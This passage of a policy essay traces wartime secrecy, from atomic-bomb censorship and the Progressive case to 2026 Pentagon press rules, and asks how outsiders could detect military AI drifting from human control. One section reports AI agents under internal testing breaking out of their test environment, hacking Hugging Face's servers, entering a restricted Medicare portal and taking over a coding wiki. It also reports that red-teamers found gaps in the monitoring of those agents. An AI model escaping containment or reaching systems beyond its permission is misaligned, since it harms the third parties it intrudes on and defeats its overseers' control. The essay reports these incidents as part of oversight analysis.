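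On June 28, 1943, Price sent a separate confidential note about atomic energy to some 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. It asked them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission, or a list of materials that included uranium and heavy water. His office had learned of the bomb project only three months earlier, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017). Papers had begun to mention the huge construction sites in Tennessee and Washington state, and in April the British had let slip that saboteurs had blown up a heavy water plant in Norway.

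The request worked fairly well, though it is hard to tell how much it added, because much of the silence came before it. In August 1941, before the country was at war, a science writers' association complained that the government was stifling discussion of uranium. After Pearl Harbor the subject nearly vanished from the New York Times, which mentioned a racehorse called Atom Smasher more often than actual atom smashers. Even with the request in place, the Manhattan Project's staff had counted 77 violations by September 1944.

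The note listed words and materials without mentioning a bomb, so PBS goes too far in saying that reporters knew about the coming bomb for two years and kept the secret. But the note was a large clue, and McDaniel thinks thousands of people could have guessed the project's importance just from reading the office's warnings.

### Why editors complied

Most editors wanted to win the war, which is probably the main reason they followed the censorship codes. It also helped that Price had been an editor himself. He believed that nobody who liked censorship should ever be allowed to practise it, and he defended editors against officials who wanted more of it. Time's *Price Control* reported that when he relaxed the codes as the war turned in the Allies' favour, he told army and navy security officers, factory press agents and other volunteers to stop inventing their own rules.

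McDaniel argues that editors also knew defiance could bring compulsory censorship, which had supporters in the government. Military censors had already shown what that might look like. In 1944 the army took an instruction book off its library lists because a new law forbade the army to circulate political propaganda, and the book contained a picture of Roosevelt captioned as commander in chief.

Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the plutonium site in Washington state, asked local papers not to write about it and, in return, promised them the story when it became public. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship* (2018) quotes him as saying that he kept his word on the day of the first atomic bombing.

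Sources differ on how voluntary this system was. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that it relied on stern rebukes, without fines or threats. But the government could still use older laws against a publication, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, counts about thirty that it suppressed or restricted under the Espionage Act and a law on trading with the enemy. Even without an explicit threat, editors knew that the post office could stop carrying their magazines.

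In 1944, John Campbell, the editor of the magazine Astounding Science-Fiction, published a story by Cleve Cartmill about an atomic bomb. Counterintelligence agents asked where the details had come from, and the answer was published science. An officer at Oak Ridge still objected, arguing that it was dangerous to collect the public facts in one place. Campbell received a stern letter and printed no more stories of atomic war for the next year.

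The same objection would apply to a reporter who used published figures to work out the average time officers spend on each target. That number would interest an enemy, because decoys are more likely to fool officers who spend only seconds on each target. An honest editor who applied Price's question would withhold it, because whether citizens needed to know was not part of the test.

### Radiation sickness

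Until August 1945, censors mainly kept secret that the atomic bomb existed and how it worked. A story about AI drift would instead be about a technology's effects on people, and could leave out how the software works. How censors handled reporting on radiation after Hiroshima and Nagasaki is therefore a closer comparison.

Accounts of a strange illness in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were already prominent in the American press before any Allied reporter reached the cities. The accounts were true. In the days after the bombing of Hiroshima, a doctor named Michihiko Hachiya noticed vomiting, diarrhea and loss of appetite among his patients, and on August 17 many of them developed small hemorrhages under the skin (Malloy, 2012). The leaders of the Manhattan Project treated such reports as propaganda, according to the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents.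 Malloy's paper, *A Very Pleasant Way to Die*, describes how Groves looked for material to use against these "Japanese horror stories".

Voluntary censorship in the United States had ended on August 15, the day after Japan surrendered, so the main obstacle for reporters in September was the occupying army. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters tried to keep them out of southern Japan and made them submit their copy to censors. Wilfred Burchett, an Australian working for the London Daily Express, took a train to Hiroshima on his own. He found that people who had seemed unhurt were dying weeks after the blast, and he sent his story to Tokyo in Morse code with the help of a Japanese news agency. The Express printed it on September 5 as a warning to the world about an "atomic plague".

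George Weller of the Chicago Daily News slipped into Nagasaki on September 6, 1945, and wrote thousands of words about radiation sickness, which he called Disease X. He submitted his reports to MacArthur's censors, and his paper never received them. Weller's son found the carbon copies after his father's death, and they first appeared in print in 2005.

Burchett and Weller covered the same illness in the same week. Burchett's story reached the public in days and Weller's took sixty years, mostly because Burchett avoided the censor, while compulsory censorship stopped everything Weller submitted. The comparison is imperfect, since the censors saw Weller's copy after Burchett's story had embarrassed the army.

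An approved party of reporters also flew to Hiroshima in early September. One of them, William H. Lawrence of the New York Times, described patients whose hair fell out and who vomited blood before they died. His story ran on September 5 too, so American readers did not have to depend on a London paper. A week later he reported, based on an official briefing, that the ruins had no dangerous radioactivity.

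His colleague with the nearly identical name, William L. Laurence, shows how officials can supply the press with its stories. Groves recruited Laurence, the paper's science reporter, in the spring of 1945 to write about the project from the inside. Groves recalled that the Times kept paying Laurence's salary while the army covered his expenses, but some later critics say that the War Department paid him as well. According to the PBS documentary *Bombshell*, Americans got their first impression of the bomb from press releases he wrote for the department. Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki* recounts that on September 12, after the army had shown reporters around the New Mexico test site, he quoted Groves in the Times to rebut the Japanese accounts. Readers could not have known how closely he had worked with Groves.

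Groves went further that November, when he told the Senate that the two cities had no radioactive residue. According to the National Security Archive, he also said that victims who died slowly did so without undue suffering and that "they say it is a very pleasant way to die". His claim about residue was exaggerated but close to the truth, because both bombs exploded high in the air and left comparatively little behind, but he was badly wrong about the suffering. An article on Bunk, a site about American history, argues from the declassified papers that he misled the public first out of ignorance, then out of denial, and finally on purpose. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and other scientists there did not contradict him.

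News of radiation sickness therefore came out within about a month, but fuller accounts took about a year. In 1946 the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organization that had built the bomb, published a report on the damage and injuries, limited to what it could release without harming national security. That August the New Yorker gave a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors. In Japan, restrictions on reporting lasted longer because the occupation imposed a press code in September 1945. Censors blocked a newspaper editorial on nuclear power as late as May 1948, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center.

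Publishing the facts did not ensure that people understood them. The historian Janet Farrell Brodie argues in The Conversation's *The little-known history of secrecy and censorship in wake of atomic bombings* that officials celebrated the blast and played down the radiation, which remained the least understood effect of the bombs for years. Part of the reason was that nobody in 1945 properly understood the added risk of cancer, as the No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum points out, so no reporter could have learned it from a source.

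In 1945, the evidence lay in hospital wards, where any visitor could see it, and Japanese doctors who did not work for the American army could explain it. Reporters would have neither advantage in a case of drift. An officer who barely glances at his screen leaves no such evidence outside his headquarters, and a bombed building looks the same whether or not he studied the target. If a reporter did get the story, a general could deny it, as Groves did, and there would be no patients to prove him wrong.

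### The Pentagon's press rules since 2025

In October 2025 the Pentagon announced that it could treat journalists as security risks and revoke their passes if they solicited classified, or in some cases unclassified, information from staff not authorized to disclose it. Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign an acknowledgment of the policy (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*). Reporters who would not sign gave up their passes.

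Price imposed far more rules than the 2025 policy did, yet the press cooperated with him far more. One reason is that he asked editors not to print certain facts but left reporters free to ask about anything, while the 2025 policy also restricted their questions. In addition, most editors did not regard the officials behind the 2025 policy as allies, and the country was not fighting a war on the scale of the 1940s.

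The New York Times sued, and Judge Paul Friedman blocked the first set of restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon issued revised restrictions that he feared went even further. In April he ruled that the Pentagon was defying his order to restore reporters' access. The dispute then narrowed to a rule requiring journalists to have a government escort whenever they are in the building. Friedman found that the rule probably violated the constitutional protection of the press, according to AP's *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight* (2026). He ordered the Pentagon to lift it for Times journalists, as ABC News' *Judge orders Pentagon to lift policy that NYT journalists be accompanied* (2026) reported on July 1.

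The escorts returned about two weeks later, after a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on July 16 by two votes to one (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). The panel paused a preliminary injunction, as Law360's *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule* reports; Singh writes, less exactly, that it overturned Friedman's decision. The Times called the ruling an interim decision and said it looked forward to arguing the full appeal, which the court has expedited. No later ruling on the Pentagon's rules had made the news by early December 2026.

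The government has a reasonable security case. People in the Pentagon handle war plans, and a visitor wandering the corridors can overhear things or persuade a careless officer to break the law. A leaked date or location can get soldiers killed. Courts have generally held that reporters have no greater right than other citizens to enter government property. The appeals panel thought the Pentagon would likely succeed in arguing that a generally applicable escort rule is too mild a burden to count as retaliation against the Times. This legal judgment leaves open whether escorts make anyone safer.

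The newspapers reply that asking officials questions is ordinary reporting, that the law already punishes staff who give away secrets, and that reporters worked in the unclassified corridors without escorts for decades. An escort also lets the department see whom a reporter talks to, which may stop a junior officer from talking. The newspapers have the better argument on the solicitation rule, because a ban that covers some unclassified information protects more than military secrets. The arguments over the escort rule are more evenly balanced.

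Another case gives some reason to be wary when officials cite security. In September 2026 the White House barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico, and the outlets' lawyers challenged the ban in court (CBS News, *Judge presses Justice Department on justifications for White House media ban*, 2026). The government's lawyers argued that the ban was about national security, but Trump said it was about "bad stories" (Roberts, *In ‘Fake News’ Ban Hearing, Trump Is His Own DOJ’s Worst Enemy*, 2026).

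These rules don't clearly support the premise that war widens secrecy. The Pentagon introduced the credential policy before the Iran war and wrote the March 2026 version after losing in court. The war may still have made judges and the public more willing to accept the restrictions.

### What a reporter can learn inside the building

Even a reporter with a desk in the Pentagon can't see AI systems slipping from human control. The officers who approve targets for a war in the Middle East mostly work at a command headquarters in Florida or at bases overseas, and their approval logs are on classified networks, which no press pass has ever given access to.

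Reporters inside the building get slower and more indirect evidence. They can ask a spokesman every month how many people review the day's targets, and notice when he stops answering. They hear that a testing office has emptied out, or that a general is annoyed with a software supplier. Most importantly, they meet people, some of whom will talk years later. Denying reporters access does the most damage to this kind of evidence, but the damage takes time to show because they can keep using the contacts they already have.

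The Washington Post's reporting in November 2025 suggests that journalists can still learn about undisclosed military actions from existing contacts after losing access to the Pentagon. Weeks after most outlets had surrendered their Pentagon press passes, the paper revealed that US forces had struck a boat in the Caribbean a second time, killing survivors of the first strike. The White House then confirmed the second strike. But the people who described that attack knew they had seen something shocking. If AI systems slip from human control gradually, there may be no comparable event for insiders to report.

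Reporters can get override rates, review times and error rates only from documents or from people who have done the work. They have obtained such evidence in wartime at least once. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the army was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for killing. Six intelligence officers spoke to him, and one said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its systems were only tools for analysts.

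The story appeared six months into the war, in a country with a military censor, which is a better outcome than the general argument about secrecy would predict. But it was only partly about AI slipping from human control. The officers said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample, so they had a human decision to object to.

A reporter could also find drift that none of her sources had noticed. She would ask officers who served in different months the same questions, such as how many targets they handled in a shift, how long each one took and how many they turned down. Each officer might think his own routine was normal, so the change would appear only when she compared their answers. She would need many sources, most of them junior, and no single answer would look like a scandal. Under the October 2025 policy, she could have lost her press pass for putting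 those questions to serving officers without authorization.

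## Limits on research, outside testing and dissent

Independent researchers can catch problems that a legislator or reporter would miss, because they know how to test an AI system and read its logs. But they need access to the system and the freedom to publish what they find. In 1940, physicists gave up some of their freedom to publish before any law required it.

### How physicists stopped publishing

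In January 1939 physicists in several countries learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

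Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs from letters and interviews how close this plan came to working. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. Prominent British physicists promised their support. The French team under Frédéric Joliot refused in April 1939, partly because an American news release had wrongly suggested that the main result was already public. Later that month *Nature* printed the team's estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

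The US government did not want to impose rules, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June the Physical Review printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had taken the first step towards making plutonium without seeing its connection to a bomb, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send possibly sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the army released in 1945, called the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. But Time magazine noticed during the war that the Physical Review had dropped from two issues a month to one, and a Soviet physicist drew conclusions from the missing papers.

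The best argument for withholding results comes from 1940, when Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could slow neutrons inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to do so. German scientists measured carbon incorrectly later that year and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can be sure, since the German project had other troubles, but secrecy did the Americans little harm at the time.

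In the same story, the Germans kept their wrong number because American secrecy left them with no published figure to check it against. If a government keeps all its measurements of an AI system secret, its own staff have the same problem, since nobody outside can tell them that a figure looks wrong.

Withholding papers was also easier to start than to stop. After the war, Physical Review editor John Tate wanted to print the plutonium papers the journal had been holding. The physicist Edward Condon agreed that more delay would harm research, but advised checking "every possible way" first because of what he called "spy scare hysteria", according to letters printed by APS News (2024).

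### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress replaced voluntary restraint with law in August 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technical information, but the line between the two proved hard to draw. The final Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data with reason to believe it would help a foreign country could go to prison for ten years. Anyone who did so intending to harm the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. The same section directed the new Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas and criticism that science needs.

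Most information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but restricted data is "born classified", as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*. It is secret from the moment it originates, and officials can only decide whether to release it. This applies even to information that a private citizen works out without government help.

According to Physics Today, a group of physicists without clearances ran into this problem in early 1946, before the new law had passed, when they sent a book about the bomb to the publisher McGraw-Hill. They had written it using the army's official history and published physics, and said in it that any physicist in the world could have done the same.

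The United States has no equivalent rule for AI. Information about a military AI system becomes classified only if an official decides to classify it, and officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls. A researcher who divides a published number of strikes by the number of officers on duty is therefore free to publish the result. Under a law copied from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, her result might be secret as soon as she calculated it. That act's definition of secret information covered the "utilization" of weapons as well as their manufacture, and how officers approve targets is part of how they use a weapon.

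### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to apply the restricted data rule to The Progressive, a monthly magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it about how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on March 9 and issued an injunction on March 28. He knew of no earlier case in which a US court had blocked a publication in this way.

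The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent reader could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, thought the article would show people that secrecy was not keeping them safe. The government replied that some of the material had never appeared anywhere, and that even public facts could do grave harm once somebody collected and explained them.

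Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country get the weapon faster. He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly allowing the article could lead to nuclear war.

This reasoning is persuasive when the harm really is irreversible and publication makes it more likely. But an official can describe a catastrophe that might follow from revealing almost any secret. A judge who compares a certain loss of freedom with the worst imaginable outcome will nearly always side with the government, unless he can test how likely that outcome is. Warren had little way to do that. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise the court but decided it would only add to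 the conflicting opinions he had already received.

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, swore that the article contained unpublished ideas. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought he was mistaken, and the two men debated this in ten letters that spring and summer. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) describes how secrecy hindered the exchange. Three of the letters were secret, and Bethe's university could not handle secret mail, so he could exchange them only while visiting government sites. One of Kidder's main pieces of evidence was a 1977 letter in which Livermore's classification officer warned that German scientists already understood the central idea. That letter was also secret, and several attempts to get it to Bethe failed.

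Bethe at first held to his opinion, pointing out that France had needed ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb despite its excellent physicists. According to Morland, who was a defendant, Kidder believed that Bethe conceded in a handwritten note at the end. Nobody outside knew about the correspondence until 1999, so neither the judge nor the public could see much of the checking done by the two experts best placed to test the government's claim.

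The injunction also hindered public argument about the case. In June Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he could not discuss the article's contents, or confirm or deny anything that others had published. According to Middle Tennessee State University, the defendants were not allowed to read one of the court's opinions because it was classified. The case ended in September without a ruling from a higher court. The Justice Department gave up the day after a Madison newspaper printed a secret letter about nuclear weapons, The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported.

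Warren saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. That is a weaker argument for hiding how AI systems are used. People can debate whether the army should use software to choose targets without knowing how the software works, but to do so sensibly they need to know whether officers check its choices. Warren also accepted that a government at war may stop the press from printing troop movements, and a general could claim that the time officers spend on these checks is just as useful to an enemy.

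### What outside researchers rely on now

AI researchers outside the large companies rarely face a court order. More often, they have nothing to examine except what a company gives them.

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system report, also called a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what problems it found. These reports can run to hundreds of pages and can include unflattering findings, but the company chooses the tests and writes up the results. The report also mostly covers the period before release, so it can't show how carefully customers check the model's work six months later.

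Companies also disclose incidents, and one in July 2026 was an unusually good test of how well that works. AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the second such breakout. OpenAI's staff did not notice until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it, according to a talk by an OpenAI security engineer that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

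OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, cites these reports in a lawsuit as evidence that detailed public accounts can come out within about six weeks.

In September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents and published six more (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It added another four on October 16, bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

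In one of the incidents, on June 18, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. On September 10, 84 days later, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly that OpenAI had taken too long, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported. Judging by emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), some of the delay occurred within the government after OpenAI had notified the agency.

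Other cases became public because outsiders investigated. Researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Another group documented how agents had taken over a German-language coding wiki from mid-May, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known for weeks, but said it chose not to disclose the episode because it was similar to others it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

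Reporting only new kinds of failure is a sensible way for a company or an army to avoid boring people, but it would hide a gradual loss of human control over AI because it leaves out the repetitions that show a trend. An officer's thousandth hurried approval looks just like the 999th, and only someone who can see all of them would notice that they were getting faster.

Third, outside researchers depend on access they negotiate with a company. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that researchers from METR and Redwood, given three weeks of access, had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They were free to publish a critical result, so testers invited by a company can still criticize it. But OpenAI could have chosen not to invite them, and a company that expected an embarrassing result would have more reason to refuse access.

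All of these incidents were sudden, and in several cases an AI agent left traces on somebody else's computers. OpenAI still took months to disclose some of them, in peacetime and when it had no duty to keep them secret. A gradual drift from human control inside a headquarters would probably take longer to become public.

### The government's own testing framework

The US government also tests AI models, but since the summer of 2026 it has told the public less about how. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models are advanced enough to need special treatment, and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else. The order did not make the framework classified.

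Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed how much power it had over developers even without a framework. It sent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a directive under export-control law, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its two most advanced models within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

Officials finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that they went over it at the White House with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this left researchers, policymakers and American allies guessing. In another Axios story, quoted by Protect Democracy, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

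Some of the framework's contents leaked at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people who had attended briefings, that the framework left out open models, which anyone can download, and did not clearly define which other models counted as state of the art. According to Semafor, companies that had not attended were worried because they might not want to join a review they knew so little about. A critic at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

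Around the same time, officials told the government's main AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, Gizmodo wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders had relied on those reports to check companies' claims about their own models.

The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them and foreign intelligence services could learn what American testers worry about. But that doesn't explain why it withholds the rules for taking part or the names of the companies that have agreed to them. Protect Democracy says it wants only this unclassified material. It requested the documents under freedom-of-information law on August 7 and sued on September 1, arguing that new models come out every few weeks, so the answers would soon be out of date. In November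 the administration was still refusing to release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The framework is a shallow secret. Outsiders knew it existed, so they could request it and go to court, but after three months they had obtained very little. Officials withheld the rest without classifying anything, which suggests that declassifying military AI records would not be enough to make them public.

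### What classification would close

If the same AI work were done on a classified network, outside researchers would lose some of these sources completely and others partly.

Secrecy would restrict incident disclosures most. Hugging Face, the German wiki and the Australian government could all complain because an AI agent had turned up on their computers. An agent confined to a military network would not reach outsiders' computers. Staff who saw it misbehave would have to report it internally, and the company that built it might never find out. Outsiders could still catch an agent that escaped onto the internet, but they would not notice that an officer had stopped checking targets.

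System reports would still be available for the commercial version of a model, but they would not cover a version adapted for military use or the software built around it. They would still be useful, because a weakness in the commercial version probably exists in the military one too.

Testers with clearances could keep negotiating access and might even see more than they do now, but they would lose the right to publish. METR's findings put pressure on OpenAI partly because competitors, customers and legislators could read them. If the same findings were in a secret annex, they would reach a program manager and perhaps a congressional committee, and their effect would depend on whether anyone there wanted to act.

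Classification would not stop researchers from running their own experiments. A university could build an imitation targeting program with a public model, plant errors in its recommendations, and ask retired officers to review them for several weeks. If the officers caught fewer errors each week, legislators would have a reason to ask whether the same thing was happening in a real headquarters. The results could not prove that it was, because the volunteers would know that nobody's life depended on their answers. But researchers could run the experiment before a war starts, without a clearance or any company's permission.

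### Scientists who objected to using the bomb

When outsiders can't see into a program, they depend on insiders to tell them what is happening. In the last months of the Manhattan Project, dozens of its scientists objected to how the government planned to use the bomb, but no legislator or reporter outside the project heard their objections before the bomb was dropped.

The objections came mostly from the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, where scientists had finished much of their work by the spring of 1945 and had time to think. A committee of seven under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, completed a report on June 11. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy because the basic science was known everywhere. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to prevent one. They proposed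 first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington. Stimson was not available, so Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory's work, left it with one of Stimson's aides. Compton added a note saying the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save by ending the war. On June 16 four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

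Szilard, who had done so much to start the secrecy, then tried petitioning the president. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version, dated July 17. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused to surrender. Compton also had the laboratory's scientists polled. Of 150 scientists, 69 preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and only 23 wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way.

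Szilard wanted the petition to reach Truman without officers reading it first, but he agreed to send it through official channels in a sealed envelope. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy on July 24, and Groves had it the next day, when the army issued the order to bomb. Groves kept it until August 1, five days before an American plane bombed Hiroshima, and then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was away at a conference in Germany, and there is no evidence that he ever saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, the army classified it, and it stayed unpublished for more than a decade.

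The slow route probably did not change the decision. Officials had already rejected the petition's main argument, which they knew from the Franck Report, and the order had been issued by the time Groves opened the envelope. Still, the petitioners had to rely on Groves to deliver their complaint even though they opposed his plans, and he had no reason to hurry. An analyst who thinks her unit has stopped checking an AI system is in much the same position if she must report the problem to the commander who introduced the system.

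The physicists had it easier in one respect, because they were objecting to a decision that officials were about to make and that they could state in a sentence. The analyst would first have to notice a change that nobody had ordered, and then persuade others that it was real.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer had discouraged circulation of the petition at Los Alamos. In 1954 he himself suffered for dissenting, although he had dissented only in secret and only when the government asked for his opinion.

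In October 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its charges included his old links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case over about four weeks in April and May 1954. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The board members had read FBI files that the defence could not see.

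The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. It found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before his clearance was due to expire anyway. Henry Smyth, who had written the army's official history of the atomic bomb, dissented.

His opponents did have a security case. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to counterintelligence officers about an approach from a friend on behalf of the Soviets. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations and said that his opinions on the hydrogen bomb played no part. Few scientists at the time believed this. Even if it was true, the charges had included his unwelcome advice, and that was what mattered to a colleague deciding whether to give such advice. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954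 decision because the process was unfair.

The threat of losing a security clearance is still an effective way to silence somebody. An employee on a secret program who loses their clearance usually loses the job too. In 1988, the Supreme Court held in Department of the Navy v. Egan that an appeals board for federal workers could not second-guess the reasons for a clearance decision.

### What whistleblower law covers

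Federal employees now have protections that Oppenheimer and Szilard lacked. The main law protects civilian employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or rule, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Similar laws cover soldiers and the employees of defence contractors.

Whistleblower laws do not protect anyone who gives classified information to a reporter or an outside researcher. To be protected, a whistleblower has to take it to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it, or in some cases to Congress. Intelligence staff have a separate procedure, created in 1998, for bringing an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees, but differences of opinion about public policy do not qualify. If an intelligence agency punishes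 them for complaining, they generally have to ask the executive branch for a remedy because they cannot take the case to court.

A gradual loss of human control over AI doesn't fit these categories very well. Suppose an officer notices that his colleagues approve targets in a few seconds. No rule sets a minimum time, nobody has wasted money, and he can't name a strike that went wrong. He might argue that the unit is breaking the Pentagon's policy that people must exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but his commander would reply that an officer still approves every target. The law would give him firmer protection if the Pentagon set a standard he could point to, such as a minimum review time or a required rate for catching planted errors.

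Legislators have also tried to protect employees of AI companies, who may know about dangers that break no existing law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or a failure to deal with a substantial danger from AI, and would stop companies from using secrecy agreements against them. The bill was still in committee at the start of 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

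California acted sooner, with a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of advanced AI developers, mainly those responsible for safety, when they warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for such warnings. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. An engineer could use the law to report that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, but it would not help her much if she were worried about how carefully the army was using the same model in a war.

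### A supplier's objections

A company that sells AI to the military can also object, with more money and better lawyers than an employee has. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks and inside Maven, insisted on contract terms barring the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, saying it must be able to use its software for "all lawful purposes". When the talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain and began replacing the company's models.

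Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A court in California had already ruled, and Michael accused the company of choosing that court to get a favorable ruling. He thought the case before the federal appeals court in Washington was more important and expected a decision within a month or two.

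The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a software company's terms of service. In its view, a supplier can't foresee every situation, and a commander can't wait mid-operation for the supplier's lawyers to decide whether a use is allowed. Michael also argued that depending on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the leading model can change from month to month or even week to week.

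Anthropic argues that "lawful" permits a great deal when the law has not caught up with the technology. The company also knows better than its customers where its model is unreliable, and manufacturers of other dangerous equipment often refuse to approve uses they think unsafe. A customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did.

Elected officials should set these limits, as the Pentagon says, but its position works only if somebody enforces the limits that already exist, and an oversight office with three of its ten posts filled is poorly placed to do that. The supply-chain designation is also much harsher than changing suppliers. Other companies saw what happened to Anthropic when it objected, and they may be slower to object themselves.

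It is less clear how much Anthropic could see before the Pentagon removed it. A supplier normally learns about its product from usage figures, error reports, and engineers who help customers. On a classified network, most of this information stays with the military and with contractors such as Palantir, which runs Maven. Anthropic probably never knew how long officers spent on each target. It did have some cleared staff, a reason to ask questions, and a contract to renegotiate, but it has lost all of these. If officers have since come to rely on AI more heavily, Anthropic will learn of it later than most.

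Without the dispute, few outsiders would have known that the Pentagon's classified systems depended on one company's model, or that officials had refused to rule out particular uses in a contract. The companies that did agree to the Pentagon's terms have said much less about them.

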